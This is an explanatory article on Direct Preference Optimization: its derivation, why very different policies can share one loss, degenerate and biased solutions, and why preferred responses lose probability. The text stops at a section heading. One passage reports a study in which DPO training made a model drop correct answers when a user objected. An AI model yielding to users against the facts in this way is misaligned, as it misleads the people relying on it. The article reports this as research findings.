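# Biased and degenerate solutions in Direct Preference Optimization, and how to guard against them

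## What DPO optimises and what counts as a degenerate result

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. DPO shifts the model's probabilities towards the better response and away from the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function that standard supervised training can minimise.

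The DPO loss can fall while the model gets worse. The model can become less likely to produce the better responses, or it can learn a habit that was common in those responses but wasn't what made them better.

When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned models had only had supervised training, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training. DPO needed little compute, and its core fits in a few lines of code. Even so, people did not find data and settings that worked until the autumn; in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) singles out surprisingly low learning rates. The first successful model was Zephyr-β, in October 2023, followed by Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B.

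DPO is now usually one stage among several. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, though the order varies. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes the same arrangement with a modified loss. The open Swiss models in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) go through DPO after reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to use a method that can produce a better one.

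### From preference pairs to the RLHF objective

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$. The product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Researchers call a model viewed as a distribution over responses a policy.

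A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one judged better than the other. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the manual for a widely used open implementation, gives an example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". In real pairs, the responses are mostly longer and more alike. Preference pairs are useful because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves.

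Training on preferences normally starts from a model that can already answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces one by having the model imitate example responses. In the classic pipeline the SFT model then writes pairs of responses, human labellers pick the better of each pair, and a reward model learns from their choices. A reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that returns a single number for a response. To connect numbers with choices, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

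$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with a probability of about 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 3 with about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to maximise the probability of the labellers' choices.

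The last stage of RLHF trains the policy against that reward, with a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly this drift is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual algorithm for this stage is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples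 responses, scores them and updates the policy.

### The derivation in four steps

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper.

The first step finds the best possible policy for a given reward. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$, which is the same as the average of

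$$\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The one obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, the partition function $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and leaves behind a term $-\log Z(x)$ on which the policy has no influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is

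$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward. When β is 0.1, a response whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's has its odds against that response multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every text the model could possibly write. The second step therefore turns it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

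$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Third, this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model. That model needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

$$\Big[\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)\Big] - \Big[\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)\Big]$$

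Both responses answer the same prompt, so both brackets contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the intractable term cancels.

The fourth step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown optimum stood. What remains of each response's reward is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, known as the implicit reward. Training then makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising

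$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's change of variables loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Every family of such functions contains exactly one member of the implicit-reward form, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. However, any policy is the optimum of the RLHF objective for its own implicit reward, so this optimality doesn't rule out any policy, and only the preference labels can distinguish good policies from bad ones. PPO penalises the policy for drifting from the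 reference model on the responses it generates during training, whereas the DPO loss contains only the responses in the dataset.

### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

The direction in which training pushes the model comes from differentiating the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

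Training steps against this gradient, so each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the model's ranking gets worse. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, one half when the two tie, and close to 0 when the chosen response has a much higher reward. It never reaches 0, so even a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin still has a small effect on the update.

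Rafailov and colleagues regard this weight as a safeguard. Their evidence is an "unlikelihood" baseline, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without any such weight. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model trained this way produced long runs of the word "when". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight, because the reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so the baseline lacks both. It still shows that lowering the probability of rejected text without limit can destroy a model's ability to write.

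The table below shows an example with one preference pair and β = 0.1, the default in the original paper. The figures are invented: the reference model assigns log-probability −40 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one. The first row is the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. The other two rows are policies that training might reach.

| Policy | Log-prob. chosen | Log-prob. rejected | Log-ratio chosen | Log-ratio rejected | Margin | Loss |
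|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| A | −38 | −42 | +2 | −4 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| B | −44 | −48 | −4 | −10 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

For policy A, the two log-ratios differ by 2 − (−4) = 6. Multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.6. The sigmoid of 0.6 is 0.646, and its negative logarithm is 0.437. This pair's weight in the next update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.354.

Policy B has the same margin, loss and weight as policy A, but policy A has made the chosen response about seven times more likely than it was, while policy B has made it about 55 times less likely. The DPO loss cannot distinguish the two because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Policy B is relevant in practice because, according to Hugging Face, the margin typically widens through a fall in the rejected response's probability, with little or no gain for the chosen one.

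In the starting row, the margin is zero even though the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability, because the loss measures change from the reference model. A policy with log-probabilities of −39.5 for the chosen response and −38.5 for the rejected one would have a positive margin and would count as ranking the pair correctly, although it would still be more likely to generate the rejected response.

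### Underfitting, biased solutions and degenerate policies

A DPO run may disappoint simply because the policy is underfitted, meaning it has not learned the comparisons. Its margins stay near zero, its loss stays near 0.693, and it behaves much like the reference model. Too few training steps can cause this, as can a large β, which Lambert describes as leaving the policy barely moving. Underfitting is visible in the loss, and more training or better settings may fix it.

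A biased solution is harder to spot, because the loss looks normal. The policy fits the labels by favouring responses or features that the data give no good reason to favour. The term comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which uses it for policies that shift probability to out-of-distribution responses, meaning responses unlike any in the preference data. It applies equally to policies that rely on length, formatting or tone.

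A biased model can still be fluent. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, a fully open model, on 1,000 factual questions that it answers correctly. After each answer, a simulated user objected in one of eleven wordings, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. The preference data contained no example of a model giving in to an objection. But in nearly half of the pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model in the same family, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping their labels reduced it to 0.6%.

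The swap is strong evidence that DPO transmitted a difference between the two writers that nobody had meant to reward. The data did statistically favour the trait, but a faint correlate of who wrote the text is no good reason to abandon a correct answer. DPO does not always have this effect. In Tülu 3 8B, whose developers chose pairs by judging responses from a varied pool of models, the same measure fell slightly after DPO.

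Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the extreme case, a degenerate policy, in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Suppose that each response appears in only one pair and that the policy is flexible enough to set every response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, while those of the chosen responses need only stay above zero. The optima therefore include policies that almost never produce a chosen response and put nearly all their probability on text that is not in the data. These assumptions are strong but not far from practice, where most pairs carry a single label and models have billions of parameters. The proof does not show whether a short training run gets close to such a policy.

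The effect of β depends on whether the reward is finite. If the reward is fixed and finite, the formula for $\pi^*$ determines the policy, and β sets how far it lies from the reference model, as Lambert writes. But when a pair has one label and no dissent, the preference appears certain. The Bradley-Terry model can represent certainty only as an infinite reward gap, which no finite β can offset. In that case β can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but, as Fisch and colleagues write, "cannot alter the final destination". For a real dataset, it is safer to plan around this second case.

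Stopping training early helps, but it can cause underfitting. Fisch and colleagues use a toy model that ignores word order to show that chosen responses lose probability fastest in pairs whose two responses are nearly alike. A run short enough to protect those pairs may underfit the pairs that differ more, so a single checkpoint can have both problems.

The word "degenerate" is also commonly used for text that loops, breaks off or makes no sense. A policy that is degenerate in the sense used here may still write fluent prose, even though it almost never produces the chosen responses. A tiny raw probability does not prove that a policy is degenerate, since even a log-probability of −40 is a probability of about four in a billion billion, so the policy's probabilities should be compared with the reference model's.

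DPO can reduce degeneration in the everyday sense of visibly broken text. Xu, Turki and colleagues report that degenerate outputs fell over the preference stage of Apertus 1.5, from 1.7% to 0.6% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 10.6% to 3.3% in the 70-billion-parameter model. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) likewise credits DPO with cutting the share of responses that never end to 3.8%. Both projects used online DPO, in which the current policy keeps generating new responses for a judge or reward model to compare. The larger Apertus model first needed a round of training on fixed pairs, because online DPO alone had left its answers short and brittle. Since these figures count visibly broken text, they are good evidence against collapse into gibberish but little evidence of how much probability the chosen responses kept.

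## Why very different policies can have the same DPO loss

Policies A and B in the previous section had the same loss, although A made the chosen response more likely and B made it much less likely. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination. It arises because adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses leaves the loss unchanged. Since all probabilities sum to 1, any probability the pair loses goes to other responses, including ones that nobody has compared.

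A separate problem is that when every label on a pair favours the same response, widening the margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it. Together, the two problems allow a policy to have a very low loss while almost never producing the chosen responses.

### Every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss

Xu and colleagues used this underdetermination to compare DPO with PPO. The set $\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ contains every policy that results from fitting a reward model to a preference dataset and then maximising that reward under the KL penalty. The set $\Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same dataset. According to their Theorem 4.1, $\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is a proper subset of $\Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$, so DPO has all of PPO's solutions and some others. "PPO" here means the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which a real PPO run only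 approximates.

The proof uses the fact that DPO and reward modelling share a loss function, $\mathcal{L}_R(r)$, where $r$ is a reward model. The DPO loss of a policy is $\mathcal{L}_R$ applied to that policy's implicit reward, so no policy can have a DPO loss below the minimum of $\mathcal{L}_R$. If a reward $r^*$ reaches this minimum, the RLHF-optimal policy $\pi^*$ built from it has the implicit reward $r^*(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels, and the DPO loss of $\pi^*$ equals $\mathcal{L}_R(r^*)$, the lowest possible value. Every policy in $\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ comes from such a reward, so they all minimise the DPO loss.

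PPO sometimes exploits errors in the reward model, for example by producing needlessly complex answers that score well but aren't what people want. Xu and colleagues warn that, by this half of the proof, any policy PPO finds in this way also minimises the DPO loss, so DPO doesn't avoid the problem just because it has no separate reward model.

To show that DPO has further solutions, they need only one example. Theirs has a single prompt, three possible responses and one comparison.

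| | Chosen | Rejected | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

"Uncovered" means that the response appears in no comparison. If the policy gives the chosen response probability $a$ and the rejected one probability $b$, the reference probabilities cancel because they are equal, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

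The loss is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. When $b=0$, a policy that produces the chosen response 10% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always produces it. PPO cannot reach the policy in the last row, because the formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies each reference probability by some factor, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under $\pi^*$.

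Xu and colleagues then tested whether this happens in training. They used eight prompts and eight responses, with one correct response for each prompt, and small neural networks as the policy and the reward model. The comparisons were consistent with the correct answers but covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of several uncovered responses above the reference model's, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also mistakenly gave some uncovered responses high scores, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The researchers attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, which also applies to responses outside the comparisons.

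The test is tiny, and the researchers picked out the cell that gives the figure of 0.23, so it does not show how often the problem occurs. But the response started at 0.11, not at zero, which matters for the dispute over the theorem.

### An example in which every response starts with some probability

The case in the three-response counterexample doesn't arise with a real reference model, which gives every response some probability because it computes token probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero. But even when every response has nonzero probability, the DPO loss may not determine a unique policy. In the following example, with β = 0.1, all three responses start with substantial probability, and the data again consist of one comparison.

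| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Uncovered | Margin | Loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.0004 | 0.1996 | 0.76 | 0.384 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.989985 | 0.76 | 0.384 | 1.55 |

Policy C doubles the chosen response's probability and divides the rejected response's probability by 1,000. The log-ratios are 0.69 and −6.91, which differ by 7.60, so the margin after multiplying by β is 0.76. Policy D divides the chosen response's probability by 40 and the rejected response's by 80,000. Its log-ratios are −3.69 and −11.29, which also differ by 7.60, so it has the same margin and the same loss. Yet a user would get the preferred answer four times in five from policy C and once in a hundred from policy D. The KL divergence differs between the two policies, but DPO does not compute it.

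Multiplying the probabilities of both compared responses in C by 1/80 and giving the remaining probability to the uncovered response produces D. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, then scaling the probabilities of all covered responses to a prompt by a common factor, and distributing the remaining probability over the uncovered ones in any way, gives another minimiser.

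If the data contain only one label for this pair, neither C nor D minimises the loss, because a wider margin would lower it further. If many people had labelled the pair and 68% of them had favoured the chosen response, both policies would minimise the loss, because the best possible margin would be 0.76. More labels on the same pair would determine the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not their total probability.

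*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) explains the same freedom with linear algebra. The log-ratios of all possible responses to all possible prompts form one long vector, and each comparison gives one equation for the difference between two of its entries. There are far fewer equations than unknowns, because every possible response adds an unknown. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, whereas a large preference dataset has perhaps a million pairs. Any change to the vector that preserves the differences for those pairs leaves the loss unchanged. In the paper's smallest example, two annotators disagree about one pair. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the two responses minimises the loss, and so does one that gives all its probability to a third response.

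*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimal policy when both the reference model and the process that draws the pairs give every response a positive probability. No text dataset comes close to covering every possible response, so the result is more useful for explaining why very different policies can have the same loss than for ruling this out.

Guo and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by a different route, which also explains why having the reference model in the loss is not enough to hold the policy in place. For a single prompt, they show that the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs of responses, has the same gradient as

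$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats a randomly drawn rival, minus one half, and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The left-hand term raises the probability of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose. The right-hand term is a regulariser that penalises any difference in implicit reward between two responses. Averaged over all possible pairs, it is zero only if the policy equals the reference model, so it restrains responses outside the labelled pairs as well as those in them. In practice, DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it penalises only the difference within each pair. Scaling down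 the probabilities of both responses by the same factor therefore adds no penalty.

RLHF has more of this freedom than Theorem 4.1 suggests. Rafailov and colleagues showed that when the reference policy gives every response positive probability, any policy that does the same is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. For example, PPO would produce policy D if the reward model scored the uncovered response about 0.53 above the chosen one, which is consistent with the comparison. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if a reward model with finite rewards reaches the lowest possible loss, RLHF with that model leads to an optimum of DPO. So the claim that DPO has strictly more solutions depends on the response with zero probability.

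RLHF and DPO still differ in practice. In RLHF, the reward model has to give the uncovered response a high score before PPO will make it much more likely, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves. If the reward model left the uncovered response at 0 and scored the other two at +0.38 and −0.38, PPO would produce a policy of about (0.988, 0.0005, 0.011), which has the same DPO loss as C and D. DPO has no intermediate step at which anyone could inspect or regularise the uncovered response's score, because that response's implicit reward is determined by the probability the trained policy gives it.

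### Whether training can reach these policies

The existence of bad minimisers doesn't prove that training finds them. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, press this objection against Xu and colleagues. They consider a simplified model in which each response has its own score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and an update to one score barely affects the others. One pass of DPO over the data then changes the probability of response $y_i$ by

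$$\Delta\pi(y_i)=\gamma\,\pi(y_i)\Big(w_i-\sum_j w_j\,\pi(y_j)\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size and $w_i$ is the total push that the comparisons give to response $y_i$: positive if they push it up, negative if they push it down, and zero if it is uncovered. The change is proportional to the response's current probability. A response that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, and training that begins at the reference model (0.5, 0.5, 0) can never end at (0.1, 0, 0.9).

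Xu and colleagues described the set of all minimisers, which does include (0.1, 0, 0.9). Ma and colleagues showed that ordinary training cannot reach that solution. They describe the original claim as false, but it would be more accurate to say that the two results concern different things. The second result matters more to anyone running DPO, because it rules out the counterexample in practice.

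It does not deal with responses that start with a small positive probability. For an uncovered response, $w_i$ is zero, and the formula reduces to $-\gamma\,\pi(y_i)\sum_j w_j\pi(y_j)$. The response gains probability whenever that sum is negative, which happens when the policy gives more probability to the responses it is learning to avoid than to those it is learning to prefer. With a single pair, this happens when the rejected response is currently more likely than the chosen one.

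The starting point therefore matters a lot. From the reference (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the simplified model moves straight to (0.988, 0.0005, 0.011) by the time the margin reaches 0.76 and never comes near policy D. The path is different if the reference model almost always writes the rejected response, with probabilities of 0.001 for the chosen response, 0.989 for the rejected one and 0.01 for the uncovered one. As training lowers the probability of the rejected response, some of the lost probability goes to the uncovered response, which rises to about 0.14 before the chosen response becomes the most likely. At that peak, the margin is 0.69 and the loss looks normal. If training stops there, about one in seven of the policy's answers will be the uncovered response, which nobody has judged.

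The formula also predicts that all uncovered responses grow in probability by the same percentage, so the ones that were already likely gain the most in absolute terms. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) contains a theorem to the same effect, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports experiments consistent with it. When Pythia-410M, a small open language model, was trained on a dataset of human preferences, chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, while probability gathered on outputs to which the model already assigned high probability.

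In the simplified model, the chosen response always becomes the most likely one eventually. Real networks don't guarantee this, because all responses share the same parameters and an update meant for one changes the others. Kim and colleagues took one training step on one pair and found that the probability of most unrelated responses hardly changed, while a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. This spillover is often useful, since generalisation depends on it, but it also means that the network's internal similarities, rather than the labels, determine where much of the probability goes.

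The clearest evidence that training can reach something like policy D comes from a toy experiment in the over-optimisation paper. A small recurrent network generated sequences by picking one of three options at each step. It was first fine-tuned on the preferred sequence, then trained with DPO on a single comparison. The network ended up assigning substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while both sequences in the comparison became less likely. Two related losses had the same effect. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also reports a shift towards out-of-distribution responses in its own experiments.

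Ma and colleagues did not see the problem when they ran a larger version of the eight-by-eight test. They used 20 prompts and 20 responses and removed none, 20% or 40% of the prompt-response combinations from the training data. Standard DPO received average rewards of 4.28, 3.98 and 4.71, so removing more combinations did no visible harm. The lack of a pattern in these figures suggests that chance variation was at least as large as any effect. Responses close to the best one were also nearly as good, so shifting probability to them lowered the reward only slightly, whereas Xu and colleagues had treated every response but one as equally wrong. Ma and colleagues suspect that the problem is confined to such extreme cases. Problems in mathematics or programming, where a near miss may be worthless, seem closer to the extreme case than open-ended conversation does.

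The two groups largely agree on the cause. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the reward model also overrated responses that the dataset didn't cover. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem comes less from the DPO loss than from the absence of PPO's regularisation. Both accounts imply that practitioners should monitor what the policy generates, because they cannot detect a shift towards responses outside the dataset from the pairs in it.

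### When all the labels agree, no margin is wide enough

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the labels on a pair favour one response. For a margin $m$, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(m)=p$, so the best margin is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training widens the margin when it is below that value, and the dissenting labels narrow it when it is above. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that the optimal margin is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference is certain. Dividing the margin by β gives the gap between the two log-ratios. The table shows the results for β = 0.1.

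| Labels favouring one response | Best margin | Gap in log-ratios | Change in the odds between the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 58 times |
| 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 | about 1 million times |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22.0 | about 3.5 billion times |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | about $9\times10^{19}$ times |
| 100% | none | none | no limit |

Large gaps can come from small changes in token probabilities, which add up over a long response. If training achieves a gap of 22 entirely by lowering the probability of a 200-token rejected response, each token becomes only about 10% less likely on average. The important difference is between the last two rows, because an optimum exists at 99% agreement, though it is far away, but not at complete agreement, whatever the value of β.

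Most pairs have only one label, which makes the preference look certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this certainty is often an accident of sampling. If 80% of people would prefer one answer, even three labels would all favour it about half the time. When every label favours that answer, DPO pushes the other towards zero probability, although one person in five would have chosen it.

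They tested this with three responses and one comparison for each of the three pairs, labelled so that one response beat both others and another lost to both. They trained for 18,000 steps, with ten repetitions for each value of β. For every β, DPO converged on a policy that always produced the winner. They also found that a response that never wins a comparison loses all its probability, again regardless of β. They consider this less disruptive than a policy that produces only one response, but much more common. It must be very common in a large language dataset, since a typical rejected response appears once and loses.

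When all labels agree, no finite rewards minimise a reward model's loss either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem because practitioners regularise the reward model and never fit it perfectly. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can balance them. Fisch and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model with finite outputs always gives the other response some chance of winning, however small. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

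Most DPO runs stop after one to three passes over the data, and a pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of only 0.7% in the gradient. The final policy therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which do not appear in the derivation of DPO and which practitioners usually choose by trial and error.

### How chosen responses can approach zero

An unlimited margin can be harmful because the loss does not require the probability taken from rejected responses to go to the chosen ones. For the same reference (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), consider a policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.001, the rejected one $10^{-12}$ and the uncovered one nearly everything else. Its margin is 2.07 and its loss is 0.119, well below the 0.384 of policy C, which produces the chosen response 800 times as often. Selecting between these two checkpoints by loss would therefore favor the worse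 policy.

A toy model used by Fisch and colleagues shows how training can move towards such a degenerate policy and what kind of text ends up with most of the probability. The model ignores word order. It gives each word a score, and a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. In an example with a vocabulary of five words, all equally likely at first, the chosen response is "the cat slept soundly" and the rejected one is "the cat slept badly". The three words they share cancel in the margin, so training raises the score of "soundly", lowers that of "badly" by the same amount and leaves the other three unchanged.

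The scores of the shared words don't change, but their probabilities fall because "soundly" takes a growing share of the total. When its score has risen by 3, the margin is 0.6 at β = 0.1, the same as for policies A and B in the previous section.

| Text | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| the cat slept soundly (chosen) | 0.0016 | 0.00007 |
| the cat slept badly (rejected) | 0.0016 | 0.0000002 |
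| soundly soundly soundly soundly | 0.0016 | 0.57 |

The chosen response's probability first rises slightly, to about 0.0022, and then collapses. Fisch and colleagues prove this more generally. When the counts of at least two words differ between the two responses, an upper limit on the chosen response's probability falls with every training step, and probability moves towards texts that consist only of the word that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

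The toy model exaggerates the danger, because a real language model takes the preceding words into account and can learn to prefer "soundly" after "the cat slept" without preferring it everywhere. But the toy model does show a weakness in DPO. Whatever two responses have in common cancels out of the toy model's margin, so DPO does nothing to preserve it, even when the responses differ by only a word or two and share nearly everything.

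IPO, an alternative loss from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, gives the margin a finite target. This stops the margin from growing without limit, but it solves only one of the two problems. In an appendix, they describe a case with three responses, one of which never appears in the comparisons, and show that IPO also has infinitely many solutions there. The target fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses, but the third can still have almost any probability.

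## Why preferred responses lose probability during training

In the toy model with the sleeping cat, training improved the loss but left the chosen response far less likely than at the start. Real models often behave the same way. When *Gradient-Gated DPO* applied standard DPO to Pythia-410M, the average log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen responses and by 26.35 for rejected ones, so the gap between them widened by 14.45.

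In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset. The same definition applies to a single pair. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, such as rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as responses that mean the opposite. Neither the loss nor the size of the drop in log-probability distinguishes the two cases.

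The effect is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it and describes DPO as tending to push the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses towards zero.

### Independent responses would not show the fall

It is odd that the chosen response should fall at all, since every DPO update includes a push to make it more likely. Suppose, as in the simplified model from the previous section, that each response had its own softmax score, or logit, and that training could change one without touching the others. A DPO step on one pair would then raise the chosen response's logit by some amount $s$ and lower the rejected one's by the same amount. The effect on the chosen response is

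$$\frac{d\log\pi(y_w)}{ds}=1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$$

The 1 is the direct effect of the higher logit. The second term is subtracted because the probabilities must sum to 1, so a response that is already likely can gain less. The last term is the chosen response's share of the probability that the rejected response loses. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.5, the sum is 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2. The sum can never be negative, because no probability exceeds 1, so the chosen response would gain probability at every step.

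Conflicting labels could still lower the probability of some preferred responses, but they can't explain the fall for most of them. Kim and colleagues show that a DPO step raises a response's probability when the response truly wins more often than the current policy implies, so a response should lose probability when the policy overestimates how often it wins. Most chosen responses appear in only one pair and win it, so the policy can't overestimate how often they win.

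The fall must therefore come from the parameters that responses share in a real network. The toy model had a simple version of this sharing, because it used the same word scores at every position.

### How lowering one response can lower the other

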